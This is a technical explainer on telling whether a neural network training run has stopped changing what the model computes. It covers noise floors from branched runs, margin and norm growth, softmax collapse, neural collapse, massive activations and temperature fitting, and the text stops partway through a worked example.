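# Detecting when a training run has stopped changing what the model computes

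## What it means for training to stop changing the computation

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as each digit in a network that reads handwriting or each word fragment in a language model. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to give the right answers a high probability.

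The search goes in small steps. At each step a program, the optimizer, draws a batch of examples, computes how wrong the network is on them (the loss) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of all weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size. A schedule sets the learning rate for the whole run. It commonly rises during a short warm-up, stays high for most of the run and falls toward zero at the end, in the phase of learning-rate decay. Every so often the program saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint.

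The usual loss for such networks is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With logits $z_c$ and correct answer $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c} - z_y.$$

Most people follow a run by its cross-entropy loss, which mixes correctness with confidence. An answer is correct whenever the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the largest other logit, is positive, however small. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that a network that gets every training example right can have any cross-entropy between zero and $\log p$, where $p$ is the number of possible answers. So the loss can keep falling merely because the logits grow in scale, and it can stay flat while the network is still changing how it arrives at its answers.

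Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, is the clearest demonstration that a flat training curve can be misleading. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets and saw accuracy on unseen examples rise from chance to perfect well after the networks had overfitted. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes fitting the data, learning a useful feature and scoring well on new data as distinct events. Grokking may be rare in practice, though. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to find the standard effect in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers who produced it on other kinds of data had to make the initial weights much larger. Grokking shows that a network can make progress that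 its training curve doesn't reveal, but it gives little idea of how often to expect this in a large run.

People who pay for compute need to know whether more training steps will do anything besides make the model more confident. People choosing a checkpoint need to know whether the candidates differ by more than noise, and researchers who study one checkpoint to explain how it works need to know whether their explanation will still hold after further training.

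### Weights, function, representations, mechanism

A claim that a run "has stopped changing" may refer to the weights, the input-output function, a representation, or the mechanism. The weights have stopped changing if the optimizer no longer moves them. The input-output function has stopped changing if every input still produces the same logits or, in a weaker version, the same top answer. A representation, meaning the set of activations a layer produces on a fixed set of inputs, has stopped changing if those activations keep the same arrangement. The mechanism has stopped changing if the same parts of the network still do the same jobs.

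If a model's weights stop changing, its representations and outputs stop changing too. Hardly any other inference is as safe. If two checkpoints compute different functions, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. The converse is false because two models can behave alike and represent their inputs quite differently, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains.

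The weights tend to settle last, and at a constant learning rate they may never settle. Distance in weight space is also a poor guide to what a network does. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights. The weights moved through different regions, while test accuracy settled into the same distribution in all four runs. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied a small image network, ResNet-20, after 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps and trained the copies on different data orders. The copies ended up more than half as far apart as the network travels in its entire training, but every set of weights on the straight line between them reached full test accuracy.

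Networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar ones. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, showed this in tiny networks that decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By adding neurons that contribute nothing to the output, they built networks that computed exactly the same function but whose tables of similarity between inputs were nearly uncorrelated. They also found networks with different functions and highly correlated tables. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already derived both results for linear networks. These are constructed cases, and ordinary training probably allows less mismatch between function and representation. Braun and colleagues found that networks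 which tolerate noise in their weights must use representations suited to the task, and Theiss and colleagues found that choosing the smallest weights for a given function removes the ambiguity in its representation.

Mechanism is the hardest of the four to define. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, warn that a stable capability does not imply a stable implementation, because the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Benchmark scores would not reveal such a change.

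### The same function from different weights

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons that apply the ReLU rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+4).$$

At $x=1$ the neurons produce 1 and 5, and the output is $3 \cdot 1 - 5 = -2$. Swapping the two neurons, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so $f$ is the same for every $x$. But the swap moves the vector of six weights and biases a distance of about 9.2, which is more than its length of 5.7.

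Next, leave the order alone and multiply what goes into the first neuron by 10 while dividing what comes out of it by 10:

$$f(x) = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+4).$$

At $x=1$ the neurons now produce 10 and 5, and the output is still $-2$. The weight norm has risen from 5.7 to 22.8. The representation has also changed, because the first neuron dominates any comparison of activations.

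The same trick works in any pair of adjacent layers. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write it with matrices. Let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the incoming weights and biases of a hidden layer and $W_2$ its outgoing weights. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries, the replacement

$$W_1 \to DW_1,\qquad b_1 \to Db_1,\qquad W_2 \to W_2D^{-1}$$

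leaves the function alone, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(Dz) = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A permutation matrix $P$ does the same with $P^\top$ in place of $D^{-1}$. Permutation works for any activation rule, whereas rescaling needs one like ReLU that commutes with positive factors. Deng and colleagues also prove that, for the ReLU networks they treat, no other reasonably smooth transformation preserves the function at every setting of the weights. That fits with the extra freedom in the networks of Theiss and colleagues, which exists only at special settings where some neurons are redundant.

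Within a single run, rescaling is probably a bigger problem than neuron swaps. Small training steps can gradually change the balance between layers, but they can't easily swap two neurons. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for such swaps between copies of one network that had drifted apart. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the loss along the straight line between the copies in weight space. This suggests that the copies differed in more than neuron order, although a better matching method might still find an alignment.

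### Making the claim testable

"The computation has stopped changing" becomes testable once it has the form

$$d_R(C_t,\, C_{t+\Delta}) \le \tau.$$

Here $C_t$ and $C_{t+\Delta}$ are two checkpoints $\Delta$ steps apart, $R$ is a set of reference inputs, $d$ is a measure of difference and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A poor choice of any of these can produce the wrong verdict.

The reference inputs must be the same for every checkpoint, or differences between samples will look like differences between models. Any deliberate randomness inside the network must also be turned off. The measure must fit what is supposed to have stopped changing. The share of inputs whose top answer changes is a natural choice for the function, and similarity scores work for representations.

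The interval between measurements matters and is easy to overlook. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) recorded which ReLU neurons were on or off for a small, fixed set of validation inputs, and counted the switches from one batch to the next. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the switching died down before the weight changes did. This is decent evidence that the two have different timescales, but weaker evidence that the on-off pattern had stopped changing, because small changes add up. If 0.001% of neurons switch at each step and none switch back, 10% have switched after 10,000 steps.

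The tolerance is the smallest change that would matter for the purpose, so researchers should set it based on that purpose rather than the data, and before they look at the result. Frankle and colleagues, for instance, called a network stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line between the weights of two copies.

### Estimating the noise floor

Two checkpoints will differ a little even if nothing of interest has happened, because the optimizer saw particular examples in a particular order. The noise floor is the size of the differences this produces, and the test cannot reliably detect changes smaller than that. The user sets the tolerance separately, based on how large a change matters to them.

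Branching the run is the most direct way to measure it. Frankle and colleagues copy the checkpoint at step $k$ and train each copy onward with a different random order of the data. The copies share their whole history up to $k$. If they also share the schedule, the data mixture and the number of further steps, any difference between them comes from the data order and any other randomness the hardware adds.

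*DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark paper on how vision models count, states the usual rule for interpreting such repeats. Two single results count as different only if the gap between them exceeds about $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across repeats and the $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both results. With only a few repeats, $\sigma$ is uncertain, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution, which is 2.78 for five repeats.

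Suppose a checkpoint at step 100,000 gets 80.6% of the reference inputs right. Five branches, each 10,000 steps longer, get 81.2, 81.6, 81.4, 81.9 and 81.4%. Their mean is 81.5 and their standard deviation $s$ is 0.26. Someone who had kept just one branch, with 81.4%, would see a gain of 0.8 points. The threshold for two single results is $2.78 \times 0.26 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.04$, so that gain could be noise. (With 1.96 the threshold would have been 0.73, and the same gain would have passed for a real change.) The mean of all five branches is a steadier figure. Its gain is 0.9, and the threshold falls to

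$$2.78 \times 0.26 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.80.$$

The accuracy of this run is still changing. The calculation assumes that the checkpoint at step 100,000 has as much noise from data order as the branches do, which is reasonable because its own data order was also random.

Because accuracy is an average, it can stay constant while individual answers change. It therefore helps to repeat the comparison using the share of inputs on which two models disagree. If training is only moving the network randomly around a settled state, a branch should on average disagree with its parent no more than with the other branches. If the branches disagree with one another on 4% of inputs and with the parent on 6%, they share a change that data order cannot explain.

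Several things change the size of the floor:

- **The point of branching.** Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to send two otherwise identical runs apart, while the same disturbance 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. Branches have to start at the checkpoint under test.
- **The learning rate.** *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on two data mixes with 25 data orders each. A fourfold increase in learning rate raised the noise from order alone almost fourfold. At the highest rate, a comparison based on one order per mix pointed the wrong way 44% of the time.
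- **What varies between repeats.** The margin of error that people usually quote for a benchmark describes the luck of which test questions it contains. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) that margin was 3.4 percentage points, and the variation from retraining was about twice as large.

Branching requires extra training, whereas the scatter of scores over the last few checkpoints can be measured from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty language models of a billion parameters, ten with different data orders and ten with different random seeds. Across benchmarks, the scatter of the final checkpoints closely tracked the noise from data order ($R^2 = 0.86$). That is good evidence about which benchmarks are noisy, but it does not mean the two quantities are equal. Checkpoint scatter can also include the drift that a test for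 stopping should catch. *ItColBERT* (2026), a paper on an Italian search model, based its noise floor on three neighbouring checkpoints that scored 0.2982, 0.2992 and 0.3011. The paper notes that such checkpoints share nearly all their history and so understate the variation between runs. The three scores also rise steadily, and if that rise is real learning, the floor includes it.

### What a negative result leaves open

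A difference below the threshold means that the test could not tell the change from noise. If the first checkpoint in the example had scored 81.3%, the gain would be 0.2 points, give or take 0.8, so the data would fit anything from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.0. A tolerance of 1.5 points would cover that whole range, so the run would count as stopped for this purpose. If the tolerance were 0.5 points, the result would be inconclusive, and settling it would take more repeats or a less noisy measure. Treating "no significant change" as "no change" rewards sloppy tests, because a noisier measurement is more likely to miss a real change.

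More repeats will not help if the measure misses the change altogether. Barez and colleagues point out that most transitions inside a network are too small to show in the total loss, so a flat loss curve is not evidence that the network has had no transitions. A change that affects only arithmetic, for example, will barely show up on reference inputs that are mostly prose.

Even a convincing result applies only to the conditions tested. The branches all trained on one data mixture, so they can't show whether a new mixture would cause further changes. They also followed one learning-rate schedule, and a network that has settled at a high learning rate can start to change again once the rate falls. Finally, they ran for only $\Delta$ steps, so the test could miss changes that come later. Someone who tested a grokking network halfway along its plateau, and measured only its accuracy on unseen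 examples, would have concluded that it had stopped changing.

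## When the loss falls but only norms and margins change

Suppose a network gives the correct one of two answers a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 0. The correct answer gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2}) = 0.127$. Multiplying both logits by 3 leaves the ranking the same but raises the probability to 0.9975. The loss falls by a factor of about 50, to $\log(1+e^{-6}) = 0.0025$, even though the network has learned nothing new about the input.

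The same tripling raises the loss where the network is wrong. If the correct answer has the logit of 0, the loss goes from 2.13 to 6.00. On unseen inputs where the network gets 90% right and 10% wrong with these logits, the average loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.60 without any answer changing. So a pure change of scale can lower the training loss while raising the validation loss (the loss on held-out examples).

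### Homogeneous networks and the normalized margin

In many networks the easiest way to scale the logits is to scale the weights. A network $f$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(x; c\theta) = c^L f(x; \theta) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and $L$ is then the number of layers. The two-neuron network of the previous section also has it, with $L=2$, because its only biases are in the first layer. Doubling all six of its parameters changes the output at $x=1$ from $-2$ to $-8$. The effect grows with depth. Tripling the logits requires weights 44% larger in a three-layer network, but only 12% larger in a ten-layer network.

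A growing margin is therefore poor evidence of learning. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divide out the scale and study the normalized margin

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n m_n(\theta)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{L}},$$

where $m_n$ is the margin on training example $n$. Take a three-layer network with a weight norm of 10 and a smallest margin of 2, so that $\bar\gamma = 2/1000 = 0.002$. If training only stretches the weights by 44%, the margin becomes 6, the cube of the norm becomes 3,000, and $\bar\gamma$ is still 0.002. If the margin comes out at 7 instead, $\bar\gamma$ is 0.0023, and the weights must have changed direction as well as length.

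A normalized margin can change even when the network's function doesn't. Rescaling one neuron of the two-neuron network left its function unchanged but quadrupled its norm, which would have cut any normalized margin by a factor of 16. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, write a ReLU network as the product of its layers' norms times a network whose layers all have norm 1. Dividing by that product corrects for an imbalance between whole layers, but not between single neurons.

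Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are only roughly homogeneous. Their attention layers use their own softmax (the formula that turns scores into probabilities) to set how much each word draws on the words before it. Larger weights in these layers can concentrate attention on fewer words, which changes the computation, so growth in a transformer's total weight norm isn't necessarily harmless rescaling.

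### What gradient descent does after it has fitted the data

Theorists have worked out what happens if training continues after every training example is right. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes that a flat boundary can separate. For gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two answers), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that

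$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction with the largest possible normalized margin and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The norm thus grows forever, while the direction $w/\lVert w\rVert$ converges. The reason lies in the shape of the loss. An example with a large margin $m$ contributes a gradient of about $e^{-m}$, so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and each step improves mostly those.

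The loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance to the final direction falls much more slowly, as $1/\log t$. Between step 10,000 and step 100,000, the loss would drop by 90% and the distance by 20%. The distance would not fall to half its value at step 10,000 until step 100 million.

Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases, and the gap between it and $\bar\gamma$ shrinks to zero. The weight norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, which is slower still. Any direction the weights settle into satisfies the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, but it may not give the largest possible margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues,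 2025) proves similar results for networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and for a wider range of activation functions. These results require that the network's departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than its output, and that the loss has first fallen below a threshold that depends on the size of that departure.

These results are for gradient descent, but most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that with a sufficiently fast-decaying learning rate Adam also maximizes a margin, which measures the weights by their largest entry. Muon, a newer optimizer, maximizes a margin based on the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix. *Watch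 Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, Adam maximizes no single margin of this kind in deep linear networks, and the final direction depends on the initial weights. Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the direction that ordinary gradient descent would find, whereas Adam on the full dataset does not. Under Adam, $\bar\gamma$, which uses the ordinary norm, may therefore not rise steadily, and a flat or falling $\bar\gamma$ doesn't show that the direction has settled.

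*Watch Your Step* also shows that, under an idealized Adam that uses the full dataset at every step, the loss of a homogeneous network that has fitted its data eventually falls as $e^{-c_2 t/2}$. Here $c_2 = -\log\beta_2$, and $\beta_2$ is the setting that controls how long Adam's running average lasts. With the common value of 0.999, the loss would halve about every 1,400 steps. The learning rate schedule hardly affects this speed unless the learning rate decays quickly. A smooth exponential fall in the loss can therefore result from an optimizer setting rather than from the model learning more about the data.

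This theory concerns networks that fit every training example. Language models seldom do, because the next word is usually uncertain given the words before it, and a model that scaled its logits without limit would incur a large loss whenever a less likely word came up. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also keeps the norm from growing forever. For a large language model, the theory describes what can happen on nearly certain predictions, but not the whole run.

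### A slow turn can still change answers

A run in this phase can still change the model's answers on unseen inputs, so the theorems don't justify stopping it on the grounds that it is "only refining margins". In the linear case, late training increases the norm "while slowly rotating the direction" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The answers to training examples stay the same, since they are all correct and the smallest normalized margin tends to rise. But a linear classifier's answer depends on whether the angle between the weights and the input is below 90 degrees, so the answer for an unseen input at 88 degrees changes if the weights turn 3 degrees away from it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions fit the training data, and only some of them generalize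 well.

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for far more epochs (passes through the training data) than usual.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
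| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Someone who watched only the validation loss would have stopped near the start and missed a drop in error from 12.4% to 9.1%. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell by a factor of almost 70, while the error fell by 0.2 percentage points. That 0.2-point gain comes from a single run, so it could be noise. It is also a net figure, so more answers may have changed than it shows. Soudry and colleagues advise using the validation error, rather than the training or validation loss, to decide when to stop.

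Lyu and Li found that the slow turn can have a practical benefit. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained at a constant learning rate reached a normalized margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss shrank brought it to about 0.0012. Networks trained longer needed larger changes to an image before they gave a wrong answer, on both training and test images.

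### When scaling gets in the way of learning

Scaling can disguise the end of learning, and it can also stop learning that would otherwise continue. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call a weight change naive loss minimization if it lowers the loss by multiplying all logits by the same factor above 1. Lengthening the weight vector does this in a homogeneous network that has fitted its training data. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 and found that, soon after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned with the direction that lengthens the weights. The cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 would mean that the update only lengthened the weights.

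As the logits grow, the limited precision of computer arithmetic eventually affects the loss. To compute the loss, a program adds up the exponentials of all the logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number far below $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct logit leads the others by about 17, the others no longer change the sum, the loss is exactly zero, and the correct answer's logit receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

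They tested its importance in several ways, all without weight decay. With 40% of the possible sums as training data, the ordinary network fitted those sums and stayed at chance on the rest. With somewhat more data, test accuracy started to rise and then stopped when collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. Artificially setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with

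$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0\\ 1/(1-x) & x<0,\end{cases}$$

which grows far more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance now generalized, even though their weight norms rose substantially.

A second intervention removed the scaling itself. The optimizer ⊥Grad subtracts from each gradient the part that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta^\top \nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta.$$

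With it, the networks generalized without the long delay that defines grokking, in one setting reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Together the interventions are strong evidence that, on these tasks, scaling delayed useful learning and numerical error then ended it. The tasks are tiny and easy to memorize, so the size of the effect in a large model is an open question. It takes little compute to count the examples whose loss is exactly zero and recompute a sample of them in 64-bit arithmetic. If many losses are zero only in the lower precision, numerical error may have stopped the learning.

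Larger weights usually come with larger logits, so these experiments don't show which of them causes the delay. To separate the two, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59 and modulo 97. Truong rescaled the weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value, and divided the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. Changing the temperature changes the logit scale without changing the weight norm.

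Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long for modulus 59, from 3,675 steps to 12,600. At the same higher norm, a temperature of 1.7 cut the time to 3,450 steps. When Truong matched the logit scale to its original value, 83% to 89% of the extra delay disappeared. The time needed to fit the training data barely changed, so the temperature wasn't simply speeding up all of training. Across a grid of norms and temperatures, the logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, and the norm added 1 to 2%. Truong measured that scale at the moment of grokking, so the grid alone can't establish causation, and the causal evidence comes from the temperature experiment.

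The result depends on the loss function. With mean squared error, which penalizes logits for overshooting a target, the norm had about half the effect and did not act through the logit scale. In a small transformer trained with cross-entropy, the effect went in the same direction, but the logits were too erratic for a precise estimate. Truong also found a case where numerical error caused a transition instead of preventing one. With the norm 25% above its reference value, 32-bit networks grokked at about 25,000 steps, while 64-bit networks had not grokked by 60,000.

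The logit scale is therefore worth recording separately from the weight norm. Its growth can slow later learning even if no answer has changed yet. A larger weight norm also means that a step of a given size changes the weights' direction less, an effect covered in a later section on the effective learning rate.

### Neural collapse, a borderline case

Sometimes the training answers are complete while the last layer is visibly reorganizing. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a pattern of this kind in image classifiers. Let $h$ be the last hidden layer's activations for an image, $\mu_c$ their mean over the training images of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images, $C$ the number of classes, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ the final weights and bias for class $c$. Neural collapse has four parts:

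1. Images of the same class get the same activations. The covariance of $h$ around its class mean shrinks: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long and spread as far apart as they can. The cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The final weights line up with the class means. If $W$ has the $w_c$ as rows and $M$ has the $\mu_c-\mu_G$ as columns, then $\lVert W^\top/\lVert W\rVert - M/\lVert M\rVert \rVert \to 0$.
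4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean: $\arg\max_c (w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven datasets, and kept training them after training accuracy was effectively 100%. All four trends continued during this later training. If the first two trends hold exactly, the maximum-margin classifier of Soudry and colleagues must have the last two properties.

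Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture that Papyan and colleagues report, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including a drop from 65.04% to 62.38% for one ImageNet network. The comparison somewhat favours the last epoch, because they chose each learning rate by its test error there. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice in every run, which may account for part of the gain. These results don't show that collapse itself improves accuracy.

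Whether such a run has "stopped changing" depends on how someone uses the model. The changes may be small enough to fall below the tolerance for a user who needs only the class label, but not for one who feeds the last layer's activations into another system. For example, if two breeds of dog share the label "dog", the first part of collapse erases the difference between them in the training images' activations, so a probe for breed could get worse while the classifier stays equally good.

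The full pattern can't carry over unchanged to a typical language model, because $C$ directions with the angles of part 2 need at least $C-1$ dimensions, and language models usually have many more possible tokens (words or word fragments) than dimensions. But later work has found a different slow reorganization inside these models.

### Massive activations in a language model

In a trained language model, a few of the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations occur mostly at one position, typically the first token, and largely in the same coordinates, or channels, regardless of the text. Many later tokens attend to that position even though it carries little content. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks massive activations through the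 public checkpoints of Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights trained for 143,000 steps.

The same three channels are the largest from about step 4,000 onward, and the ratio of the largest channel to the median one has mostly settled by step 10,000. But the leading group becomes more isolated over training. When channels are sorted by size, the largest ratio between neighbours grows from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. The top three channels' share of the token's squared length rises from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at the end.

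So three reasonable measurements of the same phenomenon give three different stopping times: step 4,000, step 10,000, and never. The activation vector also changes direction rather than scaling uniformly, because a few channels come to dominate while others fade. It is less clear how much this affects the model's output. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three surviving channels lowered attention to the position by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. The channels evidently compensate for one another, so a change in any one of them may have little effect.

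Recording a ratio's numerator and denominator is more informative than recording the ratio alone. In a smaller model that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, the ratio of the largest channel to the median kept rising while the largest channel was shrinking, because the median shrank faster. They also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation size. The median activation fell by 11% at a constant learning rate with weight decay, but kept rising without it. A drift in activation size late in a run may therefore come from the balance between the optimizer and weight decay.

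### Fitting one temperature

If two checkpoints differ only in the scale of their logits, multiplying one checkpoint's logits by a single number should give the other's. Truong's experiments used a temperature to control the logit scale during training, a method he credits to a 2017 paper on calibration by Chuan Guo and colleagues. The same method works after training as a test of whether two checkpoints differ only in scale.

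Let $z_c(x)$ be the earlier checkpoint's logits on a reference input $x$, and $p_B(c\mid x)$ the later checkpoint's probabilities. Divide the earlier logits by a temperature $T$ and convert them to probabilities:

$$p_A^{(T)}(c\mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}}.$$

Then find the $T$ that minimizes the average divergence over the set $R$ of reference inputs,

$$D(T) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\sum_c p_B(c\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_B(c\mid x)}{p_A^{(T)}(c\mid x)}.$$

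This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. $D$ is a convex function of $1/T$, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum. $D(1)$ is the total change between the checkpoints, and the minimum $D(T^*)$ is the part that remains after the best rescaling. A $T^*$ below 1 means the later checkpoint is more confident.

If the earlier checkpoint has margins of 2 and 1 on two reference inputs with two possible answers each, and the later checkpoint has margins of 6 and 3, then $T^*=1/3$ and rescaling removes all the divergence. If the later margins are instead 6 and 1, the answers are still unchanged, but one temperature can't triple the first margin and leave the second alone. The best single temperature, $T^* = 0.66$, reduces the average divergence from 0.057 to 0.031, so more than half of the change is something other than scale.

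The remainder will never be exactly zero in a real run, so it needs a noise floor. The remainder after fitting a temperature between each pair of branches from the previous section provides one. If the remainder between the parent and a branch is no larger than that, the test has found nothing beyond scale and noise. It also helps to count the changed top answers, because a temperature never alters a ranking and so cannot explain any of these changes.

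Several things can make the test misleading. Training may sharpen easy predictions more than hard ones, which leaves a remainder even if every ranking is intact, so a positive result does not by itself show that the network has learned something new. Fitting the test separately to groups such as code, arithmetic and prose helps expose a change confined to a few inputs. Reference inputs from the training set are a poor choice if the network has already fitted them, since the slow turn shows up mainly on unseen inputs. Saturated outputs need logits stored at high precision, because a probability rounded to zero makes the divergence infinite or meaningless. A small remainder is evidence only about the outputs, and the mechanism that produces them may still have changed.

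### Why scale matters for a language model

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the output of a classifier that always returns its top answer. But a language model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, at a sampling temperature that the user or developer has fixed. Tripling the logits then has the same effect as cutting that temperature to a third.

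With the earlier example's logits of 2 and 0, a model that faces 100 such choices while writing a text takes the less likely option about 12 times. Tripling the logits reduces this to 0.25 times on average, and in 78% of texts the model never takes that option. The later checkpoint therefore writes less varied text, repeats itself more across samples, and shows its rarer behaviours, creative or harmful, less often. A safety evaluation that counts rare failures at a fixed temperature could show an improvement even though the model ranks every continuation as before. Probability thresholds have the same problem. A filter that accepts answers above 0.9 would reject an answer at its original probability of 0.88 and accept the same answer at 0.9975 after rescaling.

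To compare what two checkpoints have learned, one can cancel the difference in scale by sampling the later one at $1/T^*$ times the usual temperature, provided the remainder $D(T^*)$ is small. If the later checkpoint will be deployed at the usual temperature, it should be evaluated at that temperature, because users will see the change of scale as a change in behaviour.

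## When the loss is flat but the network is still learning

The overall loss can stay flat while the network changes considerably. Suppose 90% of the reference inputs are prose, with an average loss of 2.00, and the other 10% are arithmetic, with an average loss of 3.00. The overall loss is 2.10. If both groups then move to 2.10, the overall loss is unchanged, but the network has become much better at arithmetic and slightly worse at prose. Even without cancellation, if 0.1% of the inputs go from a loss of 3 to a loss of 0, the average falls by only 0.003.

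The loss can stay flat while a network gets more answers right, if the network also becomes less confident. For example, on ten inputs with two possible answers each, a network that gets eight right with a margin of 2 and two wrong with a margin of −2 has a loss of 0.527. A network that gets all ten right with a margin of about 0.37 has the same loss.

The last layer (the readout) turns the representation into logits, and it can also lag behind the layers below it. If the representation now contains the answer but the readout still relies on something else, the improvement will not show up in the loss or the accuracy.

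### Generalizing at a nearly level loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan produced such a case on purpose. Their network receives two numbers from 0 to 30 and must give the sum modulo 31, that is, the remainder after division by 31. It has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Of the 961 possible pairs it trains on 768, and the other 193 test whether it generalizes. The hidden weights follow an unusual rule:

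$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t + \eta\,\frac{UZ^\top}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

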